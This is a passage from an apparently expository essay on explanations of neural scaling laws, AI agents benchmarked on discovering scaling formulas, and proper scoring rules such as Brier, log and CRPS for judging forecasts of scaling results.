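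Later researchers have tried to strengthen the skill model's premises. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies from a model of how data points form clusters, instead of assuming it. It also suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skill model to propose a joint law for model size and distinct data, in which a larger model helps more when there is more data. But it acknowledges that the separate derivations for size and data do not determine the joint formula.

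A third explanation, superposition, does not need a power law in the data. In superposition, a model represents more features, such as words or concepts, than it has dimensions. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another in a space with m dimensions, so some features must overlap. For many well-spread directions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m. If this overlap causes the error, the loss should be inversely proportional to m, the model's width.

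*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this in a small network that compresses and reconstructs artificial features. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the skill model. When it stored all the features with overlaps, the exponent was close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions and rose above 1 when the frequencies were very uneven.

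The researchers then examined four public families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the models' token representations fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1, but each is about two standard errors below it. The larger models also usually have more layers, so width isn't the only thing that changes between models.

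### Width, depth and training time

In 2026 the same group extended the theory to depth and training time. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) that most layers make similar small corrections with independent errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors makes the mean squared error proportional to 1/ℓ, so the part of the loss caused by these errors should be inversely proportional to depth. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal representation by similar small amounts for 99.6 per cent of tokens. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) objects that this account does not explain why the layers are similar.

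*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument about training time. Language models use the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, and giving nearly all the probability to one token requires large differences between the scores. In a simplified one-layer model, where s is the typical size of the scores, the excess loss falls as 1/s and the gradient that increases s falls as 1/s². Then ds/dτ is proportional to 1/s², where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate. Integrating gives s³ proportional to τ, so the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3). This holds only while s is large but still well below its final value.

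If each training step uses new text, τ is roughly proportional to D, so the exponent for data should also be 1/3. The group fitted all three terms to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs.

| Input | Theoretical exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Data | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The agreement is good, but most of it came after the fact. Researchers had published data exponents for these runs years earlier. For depth, existing theories allowed a power law or an exponential decline, and the group's own toy models gave exponents of either 1 or 3. The fit helped the group choose among these possibilities, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The fitted data exponent is about three standard errors below one third. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes the gap to D being only roughly proportional to τ, and reports exponents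 close to one third for Pythia models, where τ is known.

Together, these results give the Chinchilla formula. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. The best shape keeps m proportional to ℓ, so N grows as m³ and the size term becomes N^(−1/3). When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, lies between the 0.154 and 0.178 implied by the original and corrected Chinchilla constants.

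Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that these exponents are fixed for current language models and that changes in data or architecture affect only the coefficients. If they are right, future refits should change the coefficients much more than the exponents. But they treat interactions between model size and data as minor corrections, whereas Videau and colleagues found a strong interaction in Farseer, one of the datasets Liu and Gore use as support. Barkeshli and colleagues' results for simplified text also suggest that the exponent for model size is not fixed. Liu and Gore acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification.

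In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues come closest to a real prediction. They start from two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, exceeds its minimum by an amount that falls as n^(−g). With D tokens of data, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn only from correlations up to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2b)), so the reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2b)).

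This formula has no constants to fit to the scaling curve, and it closely matched the curves of models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory also implied that the learning curves for different context lengths would become a single curve after rescaling, and they approximately did. The theory therefore led to a new regularity rather than only explaining an old one. However, the team estimated g from the model it had trained on the most data, so a forecaster would have to train a good model before using the formula.

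In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the exponent depends on the text, while the one-third law gives the same exponent for any text whose next-token probabilities are sufficiently concentrated. The two may apply in different regimes, since their theory considers models limited only by data. Training one architecture on several texts with different values of g/(2b) would be a useful test, and the prediction that proved correct would count as a genuine forecast.

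According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, superposition also implies that the power law for width should end once the width equals the vocabulary size. Nobody has tested this. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the shape that Liu and Gore consider optimal, with a width of about 64 times the number of layers, would reach that point at around 23 trillion parameters. Liu also speculates that better architectures could raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to at most 1/2. At 1/2, halving the reducible loss would take 4 times as much compute instead of 64 times. That would clearly be a new law, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture.

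### Formulas found by AI agents

AI agents can already do part of the search. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 5,000 experiments from earlier papers into a benchmark called SLDBench. An agent receives the results of small runs and writes a formula, which the benchmark tests on larger runs that the agent hasn't seen. The same formula must apply to every group of runs in a task (one group per architecture, for example), but its constants can differ between groups.

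Lin and colleagues' own evolutionary agent, SLDAgent, repeatedly modifies both a formula and the program that fits its constants, and builds on the versions that do well. They report that its formulas extrapolated more accurately than the established human-written laws on every task, while existing agents struggled. The benchmark has only seven or eight tasks, depending on the version of the abstract, and the same team designed the agent and the benchmark. Still, the result makes it plausible that people have not found the best formulas for data they already have.

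Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, made the problem more realistic by requiring agents to spend resources on experiments. They collected 127 scenarios and kept 30 on which a standard power law extrapolated poorly. An agent sees a list of possible runs and how much of a resource, usually training compute, each one uses. It chooses runs, sees their results, revises its formula, and decides when to stop. Eight agent systems attempted each task three times with all the data supplied and three times choosing runs in this way. Their score was R² on the hidden runs, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as using the average of those runs.

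| Outcome on the hidden runs | All data supplied | Agent buys data |
|---|---|---|
| R² of 0 or less, or no valid score | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| R² above 0.5 | 72.2% | 46.4% |
| R² above 0.9 | 19.3% | 8.2% |

When the systems were given all the data, their median scores were nearly the same, between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to buy data, the medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, typically spent 4 per cent of the cost of the full list. Agents that bought everything did about as well as agents that were given everything, so the lower scores came from choosing experiments poorly.

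The agents tended to choose small runs, which often can't distinguish between rival formulas. In one case an agent estimated a curve's shape from four groups of image models and assumed the same shape for 14 others, though it had run only two small models from each. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96 per cent of the squared error. A few larger runs could have exposed the mistake.

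Even a successful agent may not have discovered a new regularity. A formula can improve predictions by approximating a known curve more closely, and separate constants for each group give it plenty of freedom to do so. The broad formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* raises the same issue because it gains accuracy from its ability to represent many different curves. A better formula is evidence of a new regularity if it implies a result that the old one rules out and new runs confirm that result. The interaction behind the Skaling law meets this standard.

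SLDBench v2 also limits agents to experiments that somebody has already run. They can't vary an input that nobody has varied before, so the benchmark mainly tests how well they revise known laws rather than whether they can find laws for new quantities. Agents that can design and run their own experiments wouldn't have this limit, but those experiments would cost money.

### Obstacles to confirming a law

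Testing a law at ten times the largest fitted scale takes much more compute than fitting it. If a team fits a law to models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, the fit takes 1,111 units and the test takes 10,000, or nine times as much. A second team must then do its own runs. Li and colleagues found that only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and that most papers that reported the number of points behind a fit used fewer than 50. The compute required need not prevent a discovery, though, because a tenfold test of a law fitted to very small runs takes little compute.

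Very different laws can fit the same small dataset. *Ambiguous Fits* fits the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searches for other constants that fit at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most and least optimistic of these fits differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predict is needed to reach a given loss. Some of this gap comes from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 per cent. But in an artificial example, the predictions of two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. If fits of one formula can differ this much, the early success of a more flexible formula is weak evidence that it is correct.

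Missing information makes scaling laws harder to replicate. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 40 described the training set-up, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. An outsider checking a law from one of the other 34 papers would probably have to train the models again. Some laboratories will also keep useful laws secret, and teams whose formulas fail may publish nothing, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded.

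Forecasters should avoid counting these obstacles twice. Expensive tests, secrecy and poor reporting already affected the past six years, so a count of confirmed laws from that period reflects them. They are a reason to lower the forecast only if they have become worse. Agents that search for formulas are a reason to raise it, though mainly for revisions to known laws. Under a strict definition that two past laws meet, a probability of 25 to 45 per cent for at least one new law in the next year seems reasonable. Under a definition that accepts any published formula for a new input, the probability should probably be above 90 per cent.

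## Scoring rules for probability forecasts

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, which makes it possible to compare forecasters over many questions. Without one, a forecaster who gives a 25 per cent chance of a new scaling law next year and another who gives 45 per cent can both claim to have been right whatever happens, because neither has ruled anything out. The formulas below give penalties, as in most recent work, so a lower score is better.

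Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters might tailor their forecasts to the scoring rule instead of reporting what they expected, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a score that removes this incentive.

### The Brier score and honest forecasting

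For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

B = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of YES, and y is 1 if the answer is YES and 0 if it is NO. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. Their expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Both sides expand to q − 2pq + p². The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. An honest forecast therefore has a lower expected penalty than any other. A rule with this property is strictly proper. A rule is proper, but not strictly proper, if a dishonest forecast can have the same expected penalty as the honest one but never a lower one.

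Some rules that look reasonable are improper. Under absolute error, |p − y|, a forecaster who believes an event has a 66 per cent chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.45 for reporting 66 per cent, but only 0.34 for reporting 100 per cent.

Brier's original version adds the squared errors for YES and NO, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the formula above. He illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20 per cent every time would have scored 0.44. Forecasters should therefore state the overall frequency of rain if they can't tell wet days from dry ones, but they can do much better if they can.

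### The log score and very small probabilities

The log score is −ln p if the answer is YES and −ln(1 − p) if it is NO. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits it to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1952. The derivative of its expected value with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

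A language model's loss is its average log score for the next token. Like the loss, a forecaster's expected log score has a minimum, which is 0.69 for a fair coin flip.

The table compares the two rules. It includes two real forecasts: Manifold's market on a repeat of the Chinchilla experiment, which stood at 66 per cent, and Metaculus' question about a model with 10^14 parameters, which stood at 30 per cent. The smaller probabilities show how the rules score extreme forecasts.

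| Stated probability | Brier, if YES | Brier, if NO | Log, if YES | Log, if NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.116 | 0.436 | 0.416 | 1.079 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.605 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.908 | 0.001 |

The Brier and log scores nearly agree about moderate probabilities. If two forecasts for the same question were 66 and 30 per cent, the 66 per cent forecast would have the better expected score under either rule when the true probability was above about 48 per cent. The rules differ sharply when an event that was forecast as very unlikely happens. In that case, lowering the forecast from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds 0.02 to the Brier score and 2.3 to the log score.

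This can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose that questions about particular new laws resolve YES 2 per cent of the time, roughly the rate estimated earlier for one of 20 equally likely inputs. One forecaster always says 0.1 per cent and another always says 5 per cent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0200 and 0.0205, so the first forecaster ranks higher, since lower scores are better. Their expected log scores are 0.139 and 0.110, so the second forecaster ranks higher under that rule.

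Gneiting and Raftery describe the difference in terms of decisions. Imagine a laboratory that prepares for an event only if its probability is above a threshold c. Preparing costs c and saves 1 if the event happens. A forecast below c then costs the laboratory 1 − c if the event happens, and a forecast above c costs it c if the event doesn't. With a weight w(c) on each threshold, the total penalty when the answer is YES is

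∫ (1 − c)·w(c) dc, for c from p to 1

If w(c) is 2 everywhere, this is the Brier score, (1 − p)². If w(c) is 1/(c(1 − c)), it is the log score, −ln p. So the log score gives the most weight to decisions that depend on whether a probability is very close to 0 or 1. It suits questions about rare discoveries or sudden breaks in a curve, if forecasters take small probabilities seriously.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that, among forecasting platforms, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. It also notes that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a platform should choose its rule based on what it is meant to measure.

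### Scoring a predicted loss

When the forecast is a density f over possible losses and the measured loss is x, the log score is −ln f(x). For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

ln s + ½ ln(2π) + z²/2

where z = (x − m)/s is the size of the miss in standard deviations. This score can be negative, because a density can exceed 1.

The log score depends only on the density at the measured value. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, considered this a weakness, because a forecast earns nothing for putting probability close to the right answer. They turned the numerical question into many yes-or-no questions. For any threshold u, the forecast gives a probability F(u) that the loss will be u or less, which the Brier score can judge. Adding up the scores for all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability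 score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(u) − 1{x ≤ u})² du

Here 1{x ≤ u} is 1 if the loss is at most u and 0 otherwise. The score at each threshold rewards forecasters for reporting their true probabilities, so the sum does too. The two researchers published a journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, in 1976.

Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent formula, E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. A forecaster with a list of simulated losses, such as the one that bootstrapping produces, can calculate both averages directly. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. For a normal distribution it is

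s·[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

Suppose a run ends with a loss of 1.96. One forecaster predicted 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another predicted 1.93 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The table also shows how the second forecaster would have scored with the same mean but different standard deviations.

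| Mean | Standard deviation | Miss, in standard deviations | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0066 | −2.9 |
| 1.93 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.027 | 13.6 |
| 1.93 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.019 | −1.9 |
| 1.93 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.020 | −1.9 |
| 1.93 | 0.0025 | 12 | 0.029 | 66.9 |

The second forecaster's CRPS is about four times the first's. Their log scores differ by 16.5 nats, so the first forecaster gave the actual loss about 14 million times as much probability density. For a large miss, the CRPS is roughly the distance between the mean and the outcome, and here it cannot exceed 0.03 however small the second forecaster makes the stated standard deviation. The log score contains z²/2, so it grows without limit as that standard deviation shrinks.

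The larger penalty is useful when somebody will rely on the stated precision. For example, a laboratory might commit its budget to a run because a forecast gave almost no probability to a loss above 1.95. But the log score also magnifies mistakes in the data. If 1.96 was a typing error, or the run was badly tuned, one miss of 12 standard deviations adds 0.67 to the average of 100 forecasts. That is close to 0.69, the most that average could improve if the standard deviation of every forecast were halved.

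Forecasters can protect themselves by allowing for a break in the curve, as in the earlier example that put 10 per cent weight on a distribution five times as wide. Had the second forecaster done this, the log score would have been 0.25 instead of 13.6. If the loss had been exactly 1.93, the same caution would have worsened the score by only 0.08.

### Density at the outcome or distance from it

Du (2020) argues in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that evaluators should always include the log score. He objects that the CRPS is lowest (best) when the outcome is at the median of the forecast, even if the forecast gives the median almost no probability.

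For example, the earlier equal mixture of the floor and shift formulas has peaks at 2.016 and 2.150 and a median of 2.083. The next table compares it with a single bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Measured loss | CRPS, two peaks | CRPS, bell curve | Log score, two peaks | Log score, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.016 (at a peak) | 0.037 | 0.040 | −1.95 | −1.28 |
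| 2.083 (between them) | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.16 | −1.70 |

The two-peaked forecast gets a better CRPS when the loss falls between the peaks than when it falls on one of them, although the forecast's density there is only about an eighth of its density at each peak. This illustrates Du's objection, but it doesn't make the CRPS improper, because a forecaster who believes in the two formulas still expects a better score from the two-peaked forecast than from the bell curve.

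Gneiting and Raftery, by contrast, think that giving credit for nearby values is especially desirable when forecasts have several peaks. I think the choice depends on the purpose. A developer whose costs depend on how far the actual loss is from the forecast should use the CRPS, while a researcher who wants to know which formula is right should use the log score.

The rules also treat overconfidence differently. Du compared two forecasts of a normally distributed outcome, one too wide by some factor and the other too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast has the better expected log score, but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS. If the factor is two, the expected log score is 0.32 worse than the best possible for the wide forecast and 0.81 worse for the narrow one. For the CRPS, the differences are 0.09 and 0.05, in units of the true standard deviation. Intervals from scaling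 fits usually leave out some of the uncertainty, so a contest that used only the CRPS would penalize a common fault only lightly.

Gneiting and Raftery found a similar difference in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from a set of five weather simulations whose spread was too small. The researchers multiplied the spread by various factors and compared the average scores. The best factor was 2.41 under the log score and 1.62 under the CRPS.

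They also tried an improper rule that rewards the probability a forecast places within one millibar of the outcome. The best-scoring factor under this rule was 0.02, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts far more overconfident. A similar rule for scaling forecasts, such as one that rewards the probability placed within 0.02 nats of the measured loss, would have the same fault. A proper alternative is to fix the band before anyone forecasts, such as "within 0.02 nats of the fitted curve", and score the forecasts as answers to a YES or NO question.

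### Quantiles and intervals

Some forecasters give only a few quantiles, such as a loss that they think the run has a 95 per cent chance of not exceeding. If r is the stated quantile at level a, the quantile score is

a(x − r) if x is at least r, and (1 − a)(r − x) if x is below r

The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster's probability of a loss below r equals a, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. Matheson and Winkler derived a rule of this kind from the problem of a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to order, which is much like a laboratory's problem of deciding how much computer time to reserve. If each missed sale costs nine times as much as each unsold copy, the seller should order enough to meet demand with 90 per cent probability.

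An interval consists of two quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/a)·(distance by which x falls outside the interval)

The interval score equals 2/a times the sum of the quantile scores for the interval's two endpoints. For a 90 per cent interval, a is 0.1, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Averaging the quantile scores over all levels and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

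For the loss of 1.96, the two forecasters' intervals would score as follows.

| Central interval | Mean 1.95, standard deviation 0.02 | Mean 1.93, standard deviation 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| 90% | 0.066 | 0.452 |
| 99% | 0.103 | 3.450 |

With 50 per cent intervals, the ratio between the two forecasters' scores is about the same as under the CRPS. With 99 per cent intervals, the second forecaster's score is 33 times as bad as the first's. An organiser who wants to punish confident misses without an unlimited penalty can therefore ask for wide intervals, such as 99 per cent ones.

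Coverage and average width are not enough to judge interval forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability kept changing. One method widened its intervals when the next value was harder to predict. A second method had practically the same coverage, 95 per cent, and slightly narrower intervals on average, but it collapsed the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The average interval score, for which lower is better, was 9.55 for the first method and 10.64 for the second.

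### Changing units and taking logarithms

Scores for yes-or-no questions have no units, but scores for numerical forecasts often do. Converting a loss from nats to bits multiplies it by 1.44. The CRPS, the quantile score and the interval score all grow by the same factor, which leaves the ranking on that question unchanged. The forecast density is divided by 1.44, so the log score rises by 0.37 for every forecaster. A log score of −2.9 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, but the difference between two log scores on the same question is the same in any unit.

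Logarithms stretch some parts of a scale more than others, which can change how forecasters rank. Suppose two forecasters predict how much compute a laboratory will need to reach a certain loss. One gives a median of 30 units and the other 200, and both use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of about a factor of two. The laboratory turns out to need 100 units.

| Score | Median 30 | Median 200 |
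|---|---|---|
| CRPS in units of compute | 51 | 67 |
| CRPS in powers of ten | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Log score in units of compute | 6.67 | 5.66 |
| Log score in powers of ten | 1.23 | 0.22 |

In units of compute, the lower forecast has the better CRPS because it is 70 units too low, while the other is 100 too high. The higher forecast does better in powers of ten, where it is wrong by a factor of 2 instead of 3.3. It also has the better log score, by 1.02 nats on both scales. Changing the scale multiplies both forecasts' densities at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between their log scores stays the same. Question writers who use the CRPS should state the scale in advance, and a logarithmic scale is usually better for compute. The choice hardly matters for losses near 1.94, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short range.

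Averaging CRPS across questions gives more weight to those whose forecasts have larger standard deviations. An honest normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56 times its standard deviation, so a question about a test score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points will count 250 times as much as one about a loss with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) proposes a way to standardise scores that keeps them proper. A simpler remedy is to divide each question's CRPS by a constant that the organiser fixes before anyone forecasts.

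Forecasters can also exploit rounding. If a laboratory reports its losses to two decimal places, a forecaster can put spikes of probability density at 1.94, 1.95, 1.96 and so on, and get as good a log score as they like by making the spikes narrow enough. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which this problem arose. The organiser should instead score the probability of the whole rounding interval. A reported loss of 1.96 means a loss between 1.955 and 1.965, to which the first forecaster gave 17 per cent and the second gave about three in ten million.

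### Cancelled, conditional and open questions

A cancelled question has no outcome, so it should receive no score. The possibility of cancellation still affects what an honest forecaster should report. Manifold's Chinchilla market was to be cancelled if nobody repeated the experiment. Suppose a trader gives 20 per cent to a repeat with an exponent above the threshold, 10 per cent to a repeat at or below it, and 70 per cent to no repeat. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is

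0.2(1 − p)² + 0.1p²

which is lowest at p = 0.2/0.3, or 67 per cent. A forecast of 66 per cent on such a question is therefore consistent with only about a 20 per cent chance that it will resolve YES. Counting a cancelled question as half a YES would distort this, because the same trader would then do best by reporting 55 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the judge doesn't cancel questions because of their answers. If a judge tends to cancel when the result is surprising, forecasters will do best by shifting their probabilities towards the expected result. A separate question about whether the judge will cancel always gets an answer, so the organiser can score it normally.

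A conditional question works in the same way. Metaculus can score forecasts about the learning curve of a 10^14-parameter model only if someone trains one. Suppose a forecaster gives that training run a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30 per cent chance of a substantial slowdown. If both occur, the log scores are 2.303 for the condition and 1.204 for the conditional forecast. Unlike Brier scores, these add up to the log score for the 3 per cent probability of both, which is 3.507.

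An unlikely condition weakens the forecaster's incentive to be careful. If the condition has a 2 per cent chance, a forecaster who believes 30 per cent but reports 90 raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.007. Selection is a more serious problem for anyone using the forecast to make a decision. Laboratories are more likely to pay for a huge run when their smaller runs have gone well, so the forecast describes the runs that laboratories choose to make. It may be too optimistic about a run ordered regardless of earlier results.

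An open question can't receive a final score, but some of a forecaster's predictions may already be testable. The earlier estimates were 32 per cent for a new law within one year and 64 per cent within three. If a year passes without a new law, the one-year forecast gets a log score of −ln 0.68, or 0.39, but the three-year forecast can't be scored yet.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved is misleading, because a question about a discovery can resolve YES at any time but usually resolves NO only at its deadline. Suppose 30 of 100 such questions will eventually resolve YES, and half of those have done so by the midpoint. A forecaster who said 30 per cent on every question then has a Brier score of 0.49, while one who said 90 per cent has 0.01. When all 100 questions have resolved, their scores will be 0.21 and 0.57. To avoid this, an organiser should group questions by deadline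 and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

### R² and percentage errors

Scaling studies usually report R² or the mean absolute percentage error, which score a single predicted value and so can't show whether a team knew how accurate its forecast would be. In the example of the two forecasters, the percentage errors are 0.5% and 1.5%. If the second forecaster had given a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.005, the log score would have improved from 13.6 to −1.9, but the percentage error would still have been 1.5%.

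They also influence which single value a forecaster should report. Squared error, which R² is based on, rewards the mean of the forecaster's distribution, and absolute error rewards the median. For the two-peaked forecast, the mean and median both fall between the peaks. Percentage error rewards a value below the median, because the same absolute miss counts for more when the outcome is small. If the forecast of compute is uncertain by about a factor of two, the best value to report is 62 per cent of the median.

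R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average outcome, so the same errors give a higher R² when the outcomes vary more. If the losses in a set of runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, an R² of 0.99 still allows a typical error of 0.03 nats. If a laboratory makes only one large run, R² is undefined. The forecasts for the five large particle-physics models look almost perfect by their average error of 0.26 per cent, but only good by their R² of about 0.92.

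Percentage errors in loss look small because most of the loss is the floor. With the original constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.937, of which only 0.247 is reducible. An error of 1 per cent is 0.019 nats, or about 8 per cent of the reducible loss. Along the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss falls approximately as C^(−0.154). Lowering it by 8 per cent therefore requires multiplying compute by

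(1 − 0.0785)^(−1/0.154) ≈ 1.7

A forecast that is 1 per cent too low predicts the loss of a run with about 1.7 times the compute. With the corrected constants, the floor is higher and the factor is 2.1. The factor also grows with scale. For a run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, it is 2.8 with the original constants, so the same percentage error is a much worse forecast for the larger run.

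## Comparing forecasters, and the record so far

An average Brier score of 0.16 could come from good judgement on hard questions, mediocre judgement on easy ones, or luck. To tell these apart, evaluators split the score into parts, compare it with a simple rule's score on the same questions, and work out how many of the questions were independent.

### Calibration and the parts of a Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds the share of each group that resolved YES. The average Brier score then splits into three terms:

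Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency of YES in each group, so lower is better and zero is perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, o. It is high when a forecaster separates the questions that resolve YES from the rest. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), which depends only on the questions.

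Suppose three forecasters answer 20 questions about whether published laws will predict the next run within a stated margin, and eight resolve YES. The first says 80 per cent on ten questions, seven of which resolve YES, and 20 per cent on the other ten, one of which does. The second says 40 per cent on all 20. The third splits the questions the same way as the first but says 95 and 5 per cent.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
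|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.183 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything about individual questions. The third knows as much as the first but is overconfident.

Small samples make calibration hard to judge. With ten questions in each group, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80 and 20 per cent would have an average reliability of 0.016 from chance alone, so the first forecaster's 0.010 is not evidence of poor calibration. The third forecaster's 0.033 is about seven times what chance would produce for that forecaster's own probabilities.

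Good calibration across many questions can also hide bias in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an October study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential domains. Michael Gilead, one of the researchers, told Globes that 80 per cent of the questions were about sport and economics (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*). The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of scaling laws.

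### Skill against a baseline

A skill score compares a forecaster's average penalty with that of a baseline on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score)/(baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. The first forecaster above has a skill of 0.36 against a constant forecast of 50 per cent, and 0.33 against a constant forecast of 40 per cent. Nobody could have known beforehand that 40 per cent was the right frequency, so an organiser should fix the baseline before the questions open.

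Two baselines suit forecasts about scaling laws. The first is that the current law will persist. For a numerical question, the baseline forecast is the published curve's prediction for the target run, with a spread equal to the scatter of past runs around the curve. A forecaster who can't score better than this baseline has added nothing to the published fit.

The other is that the past rate of revision continues. Researchers revised the 2020 law for language models three times in about six years, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The formula used earlier for counting discoveries gives a 42 per cent chance of at least one more revision in the next year. Someone who expects the law to persist might say 5 per cent. They should not say zero, because a single revision would then give them an infinite log score.

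The choice between these baselines can change how good a forecaster looks. If three of ten comparable laws undergo a revision in a year, a constant forecast of 42 per cent has a Brier score of 0.22 and a constant forecast of 5 per cent has 0.27. A forecaster who scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.11 against the first and 0.27 against the second, so organisers should publish skill against both baselines.

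### Baseline and peer scores on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores derived from the log score. On both, higher is better, unlike the penalties used so far. The baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no question it amounts to

100·(1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0, and a forecast of 80 per cent scores +68 if right and −132 if wrong. Metaculus restricts probabilities to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, so the worst possible score is −897.

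Equal probabilities are easy to beat on questions about rare events. If 2 per cent of such questions resolve YES, a forecaster who knows only that frequency and says 2 per cent every time will average a baseline score of about +86. The median on the site's yes-or-no questions was +17 in November 2023. A high baseline score may therefore mean only that the forecaster chose questions with predictable answers.

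The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question.

| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | +73 |
| 50% | 0 | +2 |
| 30% | −74 | −75 |

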